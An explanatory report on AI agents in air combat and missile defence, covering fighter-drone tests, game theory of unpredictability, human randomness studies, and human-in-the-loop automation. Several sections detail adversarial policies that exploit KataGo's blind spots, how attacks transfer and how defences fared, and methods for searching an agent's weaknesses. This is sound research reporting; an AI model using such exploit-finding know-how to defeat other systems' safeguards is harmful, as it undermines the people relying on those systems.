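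General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that it also fired at a digital target, over a test range in California. The novelty was mechanical, because the missile came from an internal bay, which keeps a stealthy aircraft harder to detect by radar. The Air Force's rule about human operators covers this aircraft too. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) says earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. As with the YFQ-44A, there is no published sign that a learned agent chose the tactics.

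Uncrewed jets from two other countries have hit real targets. In December 2025 an Australian Boeing-made MQ-28 Ghost Bat struck a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, and Turkey's Kizilelma has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. These were harder tests of the aircraft and missile than firing at a digital target. But Breaking Defense and Rogoway mention them only briefly, and don't say who authorised the shots or what kind of software controlled the aircraft. The shots are evidence that an uncrewed jet can carry a missile to the right place and release it, but an aircraft under close human direction could do the same.

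### Pilots as opponents and as judges

Published research has so far supplied mostly tools rather than the missing comparison, even though universities have fewer secrets to protect than air forces.

Dantas and colleagues simulated fights between two pairs of F-16s that approached each other head-on from 37 to 111 kilometres apart. Each aircraft had a radar, a radar warning receiver, a datalink and six missiles. A learned policy controlled only manoeuvring during the engagement, while rules written by experts handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. In the harder version, both aircraft on one side used the same policy.

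The main part of the reward depended on which way each aircraft was pointing. Take one blue aircraft and one red aircraft. If blue's nose is *β* degrees away from red, and red's nose is *ρ* degrees away from blue, the pair contributes:

(*ρ* − *β*) / 180

The blue team's reward is the average over all four pairs. Suppose the first blue aircraft points almost at one red aircraft, with *β* = 10 and *ρ* = 150, and that pair contributes 0.78. The other red aircraft has the same advantage over the second blue aircraft, so that pair contributes −0.78. If the other two pairs contribute nothing, the team's reward is zero. An agent rewarded only for its own position would have received 0.78 while its partner was in danger. In early trials, agents trained with such individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, although the researchers did not test this in a controlled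 comparison.

Brazilian Air Force pilots with experience of long-range combat then watched recordings of the trained agents and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target like those in their own training. Dantas and colleagues do not say how many pilots took part. Recognition is also weak evidence that the agents fought well, because a manoeuvre's familiarity does not show whether it would win. Heron's head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight, for example, would probably have looked wrong to many instructors. The researchers also acknowledge that the aircraft stayed at one altitude and that the opponents never adapted, so the policy may have learned to beat a predictable enemy.

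Selmonaj and colleagues built a system that lets people fly with or against learned agents from a simulator cockpit. The agents choose between attacking, defending and manoeuvring for position, and they won 80% of simulated fights with ten aircraft on each side. Their opponents were also software, but chose among the same three behaviours at random, with fixed probabilities. The result therefore shows that choosing a behaviour to suit the situation works better than choosing at random. The researchers plan to collect pilots' feedback but report no trial with pilots.

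### What a fair comparison would need

Both sides would need the same type of aircraft, sensors and missiles, and would have to swap starting positions. The agent should receive only what the sensors deliver, and the pilot should see the same fused data on a modern display. A third group, made up of pilots advised by an agent, would be worth including because Saab and others expect to use agents that way.

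The opponents must also be free to try to win. A separate team should choose the jamming, decoys and equipment failures, and keep them secret from the agent's developers until the test. Otherwise the developers could train the agent for those specific conditions, and the results would be little guide to how it would perform in a war. Pilots should fight the same agent several times, because a weakness may take time to find. The developers should then be allowed to update the agent, as they would in service.

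The scenarios should include friendly and civilian aircraft, and the score should count wrong shots, lost aircraft, missiles used and mission success as well as kills. Air forces have real reasons to hide details of their sensors and tactics, but they could still publish the number of fights, the number of pilots and the results for each side.

A reliable comparison would need more fights than any test so far has included. Suppose the agent's true chance of beating a pilot is 60%. Testers would need about 194 independent fights to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even contest at the usual 5% significance level. Fights by the same pilot are not independent, because some pilots are better than others. If each pilot flies ten fights, and differences between pilots account for a tenth of the variation in results, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.9 to about 370 fights, or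 37 pilots.

The X-62A flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, and at that rate 370 fights would take about 110 flights. Testers could run most of the fights in a simulator with pilots at the controls, at far lower cost. They would then repeat a smaller number in real aircraft to check whether the agent's advantage or disadvantage in the simulator is the same in the air.

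## Can human unpredictability defeat a predictive machine?

The earlier argument for unpredictable pilots assumed that an AI agent must predict its opponent correctly to win. Game theory gives a good reason to reject that assumption, because in many contests a player can randomize its choices so that an opponent gains nothing by being unpredictable. Experiments with game-playing programs are more encouraging for pilots, because the agents engineers build do not play in this ideal way. One top-ranked Go program lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur who knew its weakness.

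The answer depends largely on whether "unpredictable" means random, novel or deceptive. A pilot who mentally flips a coin to decide which way to turn is acting randomly. A pilot who flies a manoeuvre that never came up in the agent's training is doing something novel, as Banger may have done by changing tactics in the last AlphaDogfight bout. Rolling left so that the agent predicts a left turn, and then going right, is deceptive. An action can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not the others. A random choice between left and right involves nothing new to the agent, and deception works only on an opponent that makes predictions.

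### Playing well without predicting anyone

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A duel is roughly zero-sum, although both sides lose if they collide. A player with a pure strategy always makes the same choice, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random among several options, using probabilities set beforehand.

Take an invented game with two manoeuvres, A and B. The evader picks one, and the pursuer prepares for one, before either can see what the other has done. The evader's chance of survival is:

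| | Pursuer expects A | Pursuer expects B |
|---|---|---|
| **Evader picks A** | 20% | 80% |
| **Evader picks B** | 60% | 30% |

Suppose the evader picks A with probability *p*. The chance of survival is then:

if the pursuer expects A: 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

if the pursuer expects B: 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

A pursuer who knows *p* will choose whichever is lower, so the evader does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 1/3. The evader then survives about 47% of the time whatever the pursuer does. By the same calculation, a pursuer who expects A at random five times in nine can hold any evader to that 47%.

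The two answers agree because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. With *S* for the evader's chance of survival and *q* for the probability that the pursuer expects A, the minimax theorem says:

max over *p* of min over *q* of *S*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *S*(*p*, *q*)

The left side is the most the evader can guarantee, and the right side is the least the pursuer can hold the evader to. Von Neumann showed that the two are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices. When both sides use these mixes, they are in equilibrium: neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

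A machine that plays its equilibrium mix doesn't need a model of the pilot. In the toy game, an evader who flips coins, follows a manual or picks A every time survives 47% of the time against it. So the premise that the machine must predict the pilot correctly is false for this game and any other that a machine can solve.

Departing from the best mix lowers an evader's chance of survival only if the opponent notices. An evader who picks A 60% of the time survives 36% of the time against a good predictor. Choosing by a fair coin raises this to 40%, which is still below the 47% from the best mix, so the most random choice isn't the best one. The training bonus that PHANG-MAN, the AlphaDogfight runner-up, received for varied choices therefore did nothing to steer it towards the mix that is hardest to exploit.

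The pursuer can make the same kind of mistake. If it always expects A, the evader can keep picking B and survive 60% of the time. The pursuer's exploitability is the difference between that survival rate and the equilibrium value, about 13 percentage points.

Equilibrium play also doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against an evader who always picks A, a good predictor would cut the evader's chance of survival to 20%, while the equilibrium mix leaves it at 47%. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) found the same thing in a small poker game, where a program that played almost exactly at equilibrium won only 30% of what it could have taken from a flawed opponent.

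Engineers may therefore want an agent that does look for habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains partly against hand-made opponents with typical human flaws, on the assumption that those opponents will not adapt. A pilot might try to exploit such an agent by faking a habit. In the toy game, that would mean picking A until the pursuer always expects it, then switching to B. But the evader has only a 20% chance of surviving each fight while building the habit, and less than a 1% chance of surviving three. An air force could plant a false habit more safely in exercises that it expects the enemy to watch.

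This assumes that both sides commit at the same moment. If the pursuer can see the manoeuvre and still respond in time, randomising doesn't help, and the evader's best choice is B, with a 30% chance of survival. A machine's faster reactions can therefore remove the benefit of randomising at gun range, but much less so at missile range.

### How random people are

Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people asked to produce random sequences fall into systematic patterns that make them predictable. The best-known pattern is alternating too often. According to *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series*, people judge a series of coin tosses more random if it alternates 60 to 70% of the time than if it alternates half the time, as a fair coin does on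 average.

Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked people to learn a small set of syllables laid out in a row or a grid, then name them in random order. They shuffled each person's sequence 10,000 times to estimate what chance would produce. People repeated a syllable immediately 4% of the time, compared with 15% in the shuffled sequences. In another experiment, people called out random heights of British men or women. They switched between rising and falling heights in 47% of steps, compared with 65% in the shuffled sequences.

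The participants were better at proportions. When the researchers asked for heights as they occur in real life, with many people near the average and few at the extremes, most produced sequences with roughly that distribution. So a pilot might pick A about a third of the time and still be predictable from the order of the choices. Suppose the evader in the toy game picks A exactly a third of the time but never twice in a row. After an A, the next choice has to be B, and a pursuer who has spotted the pattern can hold survival to 30%. After a B, the next choice is A half the time, and survival is 40%. The average is about 37%, nearly as bad as picking A 60% of the time.

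Laboratory subjects are mostly students with little at stake. Professional athletes have far more practice and much stronger reasons to be unpredictable. A tennis serve is very like the toy game, since the server chooses a side to aim at and the receiver chooses a side to lean towards. In equilibrium, serves to each side should win equally often, because otherwise the server would use the better one more.

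*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) tested this on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 professional tennis matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory closely. Women's fitted it less well overall, but fitted it closely when the receiver was in the top half of the rankings. However, both men and women served in sequences that were partly predictable from earlier serves, though higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men.

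*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) reported a less favourable result for many of the same players. It counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction, allowed for the effect of one serve on the next, and used the chance of winning a whole service game instead of a single point. With these changes, it found that most of the elite men it studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, were not at equilibrium. It calculated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better.

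That figure assumes Djokovic would keep receiving in the same way. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategy, because a receiver would eventually learn it. Tennis scoring also magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Top players seem to be near equilibrium on any one point, but their small errors add up. Anderson and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to wrong beliefs about which serves work against which opponent. A pilot's beliefs about an unfamiliar agent would probably be much less accurate, since the pilot would have to guess the numbers in the table.

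Software can predict some of these choices. Zhu and Naikar (2026), in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, trained models on the score, the players' estimated fatigue and the results of earlier serves, without any view of the server's body. The models picked the right one of three directions for about 49% of men's first serves and 44% of women's. A better baseline than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, is always guessing the player's most common direction. If a player serves wide on 45% of points, always guessing "wide" is right 45% of the time without finding any pattern in the order of serves.

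The best results for human unpredictability come from penalty kicks in football. Gauriot and colleagues summarise a study of 1,417 kicks in which only 2 of 22 kickers scored significantly more often on one side than the other, when about one would do so by chance. Each kicker took so few kicks, though, that the test could miss one who was some way from equilibrium. Experience in a high-stakes job doesn't guarantee that people mix their choices well. Anderson and colleagues cite strong evidence against equilibrium play in baseball pitching and in some American football decisions.

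Fighter pilots, like the athletes, have trained for years. But a tennis professional makes about 100 serving decisions in a match and learns the result of each within seconds, while no pilot has evaded that many real missiles. However, the enemy has very little data on any one pilot's habits. It may have much more on the habits that all of an air force's pilots learn from the same manuals, and a predictive agent could most easily use those.

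A computer has none of these problems. It can generate random numbers from electrical noise in a circuit and use them to choose actions in any proportions its designers want. A pilot could carry the same device and follow its output, so randomness is no reason to prefer a human to a machine.

### Learned agents are not equilibrium players

Air combat has too many positions, speeds and possible plans to be solved like a two-by-two table, so engineers train an agent and hope it ends up hard to exploit. A common method is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself.

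The toy game shows how self-play can fail. If the pursuer always expects A, the evader learns to pick B, so the pursuer learns to expect B. The evader then goes back to A, the pursuer does too, and both are where they started. Each new version beats the one before it but gets no closer to the equilibrium mix. *AgilePE* (2026), on drones that chase and evade each other, lists this cycling among the known faults of simple self-play, along with forgetting how to beat earlier opponents.

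The usual remedy is to keep the old versions and train against a mixture of them, which engineers call fictitious self-play. In the toy game, an evader facing a mixture of past pursuers can no longer win by reversing its last choice, and the average of its choices approaches the equilibrium mix. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method wastes time on old versions that are much too weak or too strong. One refinement is to pick the more challenging versions more often, much as PHANG-MAN's training did.

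PHANG-MAN's tests suggest that dogfighting has some of this circular structure. Pope and colleagues found that none of its three kinds of policy was best against every opponent and from every starting position. In sets of 100 bouts, the conservative shooter averaged 28 wins against the most aggressive agents and 22 against the most defensive, while the aggressive shooter averaged 19 and 22 respectively. A pilot who knew which policy was in control might gain by flying in the style it handles worst. But the selector could change policies ten times a second, so the pilot would have to identify the policy quickly.

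Some designers give their agents few options. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each aircraft switches between three trained behaviours: engaging, attacking and defending. The paper's reasoning is that real tactics favour simplicity and robustness over a wide variety of actions. Having fewer options makes an agent easier to test, but probably also makes its behaviour easier for an enemy to learn.

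### The Go program that lost to a ring of stones

The best evidence that a very strong agent can have a crippling weakness comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Both players can see the whole board, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise its moves, and neither player can deceive the other about the position.

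Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not the network's parameters.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that, the next adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

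This worked less often when KataGo searched further ahead. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Agents such as PHANG-MAN do not search ahead, so they are more like KataGo with no search.

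The adversary could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, but it was a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a novice who worked on the project, beat it in both games listed in *Human games*, a page of the team's records. KataGo was much better than people on average, but that did not make it safe against an opponent that searched for its mistakes.

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, then learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He was one level below the top amateur rank, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He won 14 of 15 online games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the server. In the other game, he captured the ring but was too far behind to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost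 never lose to anyone.

The strongest evidence for the pilot's side is that a person repeatedly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by playing in a way it could not handle, with no advantage in speed or calculation. Better sensors would not have prevented these losses, because KataGo always had complete information about the board.

### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against an updated version. After more training, the adversary used a slight variation on the same trick to win 47% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

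In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence further and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

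| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to take one back. The other attackers used new forms of the ring. The variations look minor to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against another.

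The defences did help, and attacks on the defended programs were generally harder to find and less reliable against deep search than the original attack had been. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions, although a separate attacker still won 42% at 65,536. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that a ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% at 4,096 positions to 27% at 65,536.

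*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs greatly reduced the original attack's success rate, which had averaged 70%. The result is encouraging, but the test was less demanding than those above, since a defence that stops a known attacker may fail against one trained specifically to beat it. As of December 2026, no published defence for Go seems to have withstood newly trained attackers.

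The transformer result nearly rules out the possibility that the fault in Go programs lay in one particular kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots gets no feedback that would expose them. Air combat agents that train mainly against copies of themselves and other software could have the same problem. Nobody has published an attack of this kind on the agents that fly the X-62A or the Gripen.

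### StarCraft and the search for weaknesses during training

StarCraft II resembles air combat more closely than Go does in some respects. Both players act at the same time, in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. It also stresses how hard it is to stop such agents from specialising against one style of play, which makes them easy to exploit.

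AlphaStar's designers trained it against agents meant to expose its weaknesses. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes a training league with three roles. Main agents are trained to be good all-round players. Main exploiters play only against present and past main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters are trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shares. The main agents then have to learn to beat the strategies the exploiters have found.

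*TStarBot-X* (2020), a study that rebuilt this kind of league, points out that AlphaStar's exploiters were reset to a basic model at intervals, yet could still rival the main agent within one training period. The main agent was never reset, so it had far more experience. The exploiters did not have time to become as good at everything, so they probably kept finding specific weaknesses in its play.

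AlphaStar also began by training on 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players, so it learned a wide range of human strategies before it developed new ones. No air force has anything like that many recordings of real combat. An air combat league would have to rely more on simulated opponents, and its exploiters could find only weaknesses that can occur in the simulator.

AlphaStar's ranking does not show that it was secure against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it, because a ranking measures how often an agent beats opponents who are trying to play well. KataGo looked unbeatable until somebody trained a program solely to beat it. The same caution applies to the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper reports that the agent reached the top level in another game with hidden information by playing only against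 the current version of itself.

### Novelty and deception

An unfamiliar move helps only if the agent happens to respond badly to it, and most bad or eccentric moves lose. Wang and colleagues tried several simple, pre-written odd strategies against the Go program KataGo, and none worked well against the version with the passing trick blocked.

Machines can also do something new. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move defied centuries of accepted wisdom and gave human players new ideas. Novelty seems to have favoured the software in AlphaDogfight as well. According to Verdict, Banger observed that the agent was not bound by the doctrine that fighter pilots learn. Its head-on attacks were at least as far outside the pilot's normal training as Banger's last attempt was outside the agent's.

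Deception may be more promising than randomness or novelty, because it exploits the agent's predictions. If aircraft in the toy game usually dipped a wing one way before A and the other way before B, an agent trained only against honest opponents might learn to expect whichever manoeuvre the wing indicated. A pilot who signalled B and flew A would then survive 80% of the time, compared with 47% at equilibrium, where the pilot mixes A and B perfectly and the pursuer also plays well.

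The advantage lasts only while the agent acts on the signal. If false signals carry no penalty, a pursuer at equilibrium ignores them, and the pilot is back to 47%. In a real aircraft, though, dipping a wing the wrong way leaves the pilot less time to turn. Hiding the signal is simpler. Professional tennis players learn to use the same motion whichever way they intend to serve.

Software can also learn to deceive. Programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies have beaten professionals at poker, where players must sometimes bluff to avoid being exploitable. An air combat agent that trains against opponents who feint should learn both to discount feints and to use them. Pilots keep an advantage if they can invent a kind of false signal that the simulator didn't include, such as imitating damage or a failed radio, and correctly guess how the agent will interpret it.

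### Finding a weakness in a fight fought once

Pelrine knew the trick before he played KataGo because the adversarial program had already found it. Its search took more than a million games, according to VICE, and about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Before that, enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting the flaw, even though they could play as often as they liked with no penalty for losing.

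A pilot in combat would have to do the same search under far worse conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 200 unusual plans beats a certain agent, and that a pilot whose plan fails survives 30% of the time. A pilot who tries one such plan has a 0.5% chance of success. If 100 pilots each tried a different one, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one plan worked, and the force would lose about 70 aircraft. Someone would also have to work out which part of the successful plan made it work.

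Someone with a copy of the agent and a simulator could make 1,000 attempts without losing an aircraft, and would find a working plan more than 99% of the time. So analysts and other machines would probably find the weakness well before any pilot did. They may not need to train an attacker, because *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that searches directly for situations in which a given agent goes wrong and works on agents of any design.

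The attacker's difficulty is getting a copy of the agent. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they wanted, whereas an air force will guard its agents closely. An enemy might recover the software from a crashed aircraft, or train an imitation from recordings of how the real agent flies. The Go experiments suggest that an attack developed against an imitation would only occasionally beat the real agent. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo.

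Pelrine applied the idea to another program much more successfully than the adversary did. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and other people have used rings to beat several more programs. Nine games is a small sample, and the adversary's games were not a matched comparison. Still, the people who studied the adversary's games understood that Go programs misjudge rings, so they could adapt when a new program responded differently, whereas the adversary had only learned a way of beating one program. A pilot briefed on a weakness that analysts found in one agent might similarly be able to use it against a somewhat different agent.

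The defenders can run the same search before the enemy does. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding each new attack took about 18 times as much computing as learning to stop it, so an air force that discovers a weakness in its own agent can probably fix it with relatively little computing by retraining between fights. But it has to find every serious weakness, while the enemy needs only one. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a separate attacker against the finished program, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into that program, and the attacker won most of its games at 512 positions per move.

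## Missile defence: how much a person can decide in the time available

An incoming missile has no pilot to outguess the defenders, so unpredictability matters less in missile defence than in a dogfight, and time matters more. A warship's crew may have about ten seconds to decide how to respond to a fast missile flying just above the waves, while a missile from another continent takes many minutes to arrive. Software already handles most of the tasks in the time available, and in some modes it also fires. Yet in the autumn of 2026 about nine in ten of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles got past Ukraine's defences, apparently because many launchers were empty rather than because people decided too slowly.

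### The time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downwards, which lets radar reach a little farther than the eye. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is about:

distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes 28 seconds.

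The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radar needs 5 seconds to detect the missile and form a reliable track, the launcher needs 2 seconds to fire, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. The ship also has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so that the debris falls short of it.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
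|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 92 s | 28 s |
| Detection and tracking | 5 s | 5 s |
| Launch | 2 s | 2 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Missile's last 5 km | 17 s | 5 s |
| **Left to identify it and decide** | **63 s** | **11 s** |

Eleven seconds is enough for a trained sailor to approve one shot if the identification is clear. If twenty of the fast missiles come over the horizon together, the full 28 seconds works out to 1.4 seconds per missile, and the 11 seconds left for deciding to about half a second. The average adult in the reaction-time experiment described earlier needed about half a second just to choose between two buttons.

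Although there isn't time to approve each shot, a person can still control the ship's response by making one decision about the whole group. Twenty fast objects arriving from the enemy's direction in the middle of a war hardly need twenty separate judgements, and a sailor has time to switch the system to automatic. The risk is that this single approval also covers an object that isn't an enemy missile.

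Earlier warning would give the crew far more time than quicker decisions would. A computer that decided instantly would save 11 seconds at most. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile about 400 kilometres away, which is nearly seven minutes' flight even for the fast one. The ship can use those minutes only if the aircraft sends it an accurate enough track and the ship's interceptors can hit a target beyond the ship's horizon.

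Ballistic missiles fly high, so ground radar can detect them from much farther away, but they fall at several times the speed of sound. The Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defenders have minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to detect and stop one.

An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, and satellites can detect the heat of its engine soon after launch, so officers have time to check the warning and consult each other. They would have much less time to use interceptors based in orbit, which the United States plans to build. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, explain that such an interceptor can reach a missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. If the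 engine burns for 180 seconds, the satellites need 45 to confirm the launch and work out the missile's course, and the interceptor needs 100 to arrive, officers have 35 seconds to decide whether to fire, possibly at hundreds of missiles at once.

### What the computers already do

In all four systems, a computer works out how to hit the target without human help. The systems differ in what else the computer does and in who normally fires.

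| System | What it defends | What the computer does | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | One ship, at very short range | Finds and tracks threats, aims the gun, and corrects the aim by tracking its own shells | A sailor, or the computer in automatic mode |
| Aegis | A ship or a group of ships | Ranks threats, matches them with interceptors and calculates each shot | A sailor, or the computer under rules the crew has switched on |
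| Patriot | A base or part of a city | Classifies and ranks threats, predicts where they will land and calculates each shot | A soldier for aircraft and cruise missiles, usually the computer for ballistic missiles |
| Iron Dome | An Israeli town or district | Predicts where each rocket will land and passes over those heading for open ground | Normally a soldier |

An Aegis crew can write rules beforehand about the speed, height and direction of a track. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that fits the rules unless a sailor stops it. This saves the seconds a person would need to decide on each shot, but the computer will also fire at a friendly aircraft that it has wrongly classified as a missile. A Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado in 2003 after the same kind of error.

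Predicting where a rocket will land is mostly school physics. Take a rocket at the top of its path, 3,000 metres up and moving horizontally at 300 metres per second. With *h* for the height and *g* for gravity, and ignoring the drag of the air, it will fall for

√(2*h* / *g*) = √(6,000 / 9.81) ≈ 24.7 seconds

and land about 7.4 kilometres farther on. If the radar's measurement of its speed is wrong by 5 metres per second, the prediction is wrong by about 124 metres, which could be the difference between a field and a school. A working system includes drag and revises the prediction with each new measurement. For rockets that will clearly land in open ground, the crew saves an interceptor by doing nothing.

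None of these tasks requires machine learning. Engineers wrote the equations of motion and the rules for ranking threats, and conventional software applies them the same way every time. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot could fire automatically decades before anyone trained an AI agent to fly a fighter. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how a learned agent would perform, though people often cite these systems as proof that AI already runs missile defence.

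Machine learning is entering missile defence mainly as a way to interpret sensor data. Defense One (2025) reported from a missile defence conference that target warning already had some AI elements, but that officials gave no details of what "AI-enabled fire control" would mean in practice. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, described it as moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. According to Peck, Northrop Grumman is working with the AI firm Camgian on air and missile defence, and BAE with Scale AI. Both partnerships have been announced, but no results have been published yet.

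A learned classifier might detect differences between a warhead and debris that no engineer had written into a rule. It may also fail in ways its developers can't foresee. Such a failure does less harm if a person checks the classification than if a launcher in automatic mode acts on it directly.

### Which interceptor for which missile

When several missiles arrive together, someone or something has to match interceptors to them. Engineers call this the weapon–target assignment problem. Let *V* be the damage that missile *j* would do, and *p* the chance that interceptor *i* would destroy it. The aim is to choose the assignment that minimises the expected damage:

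Σ over *j* of *V*ⱼ × Π over the interceptors *i* fired at *j* of (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

The product is the chance that missile *j* survives every interceptor fired at it, if the interceptors' misses are independent.

As a small example with invented figures, a base has one Patriot interceptor and one cheaper short-range interceptor left. A drone is a minute away and would do 1 unit of damage. A ballistic missile will arrive a minute later and would do 10. The chances of destroying them are:

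| | Drone | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Patriot interceptor** | 90% | 70% |
| **Short-range interceptor** | 80% | 0% |

A program that always took the best available shot at the nearest threat would fire the Patriot interceptor at the drone. The base would then have nothing that could hit the ballistic missile, and the expected damage would be 0.1 + 10, or 10.1 units. Firing the short-range interceptor at the drone is slightly less likely to stop it, but saves the Patriot for the missile and reduces the expected damage to 0.2 + 3, or 3.2 units.

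With 20 interceptors and 10 missiles, there are 10²⁰ ways of giving each interceptor a target. A computer can't check them all, but standard methods find a good plan in a fraction of a second, which no crew could do by hand. Software can do this without being allowed to fire. But the plan is only as good as its figures, and the values of *V* are judgements. Somebody has to decide how much a power station matters compared with an airfield, and also how many interceptors to keep for the next day.

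Firing as soon as possible can also waste interceptors on a single target. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, a crew that fires two at once destroys the missile 91% of the time. A crew that fires one, checks the result and fires a second only after a miss has the same success rate but uses 1.3 interceptors on average. With 20 interceptors, the first crew can engage 10 missiles and the second about 15.

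The time budget determines whether the crew can wait to see if the first interceptor hit before firing another. Suppose the ship in the example needs 2 seconds to check a result. Against the slower missile, the crew could take up to 52 seconds over the first decision and still have time for a second shot. Against the faster one, leaving time for a second shot would mean firing the first interceptor before the missile came over the horizon, so the ship has to fire all the interceptors it intends to use in a single salvo. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* notes that crews commonly fire several interceptors at each target to raise the chance of a hit. Faster software would save interceptors if the crew used the extra seconds to wait for a result instead of firing the same salvo earlier.

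### Golden Dome and the question of who turns up the automation

The largest planned test of these ideas is Golden Dome, a shield President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole United States from missile attack. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due in 2028, would connect existing systems to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy, including lasers. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for interceptors based in orbit, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

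General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, told a conference on 14 September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. They report that he expects to automate more of the work as an attack speeds up. The system would therefore have a human in the loop on most days and move towards a human on the loop, or out of it, during a large attack. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior American commanders expect AI to have a key role in the system.

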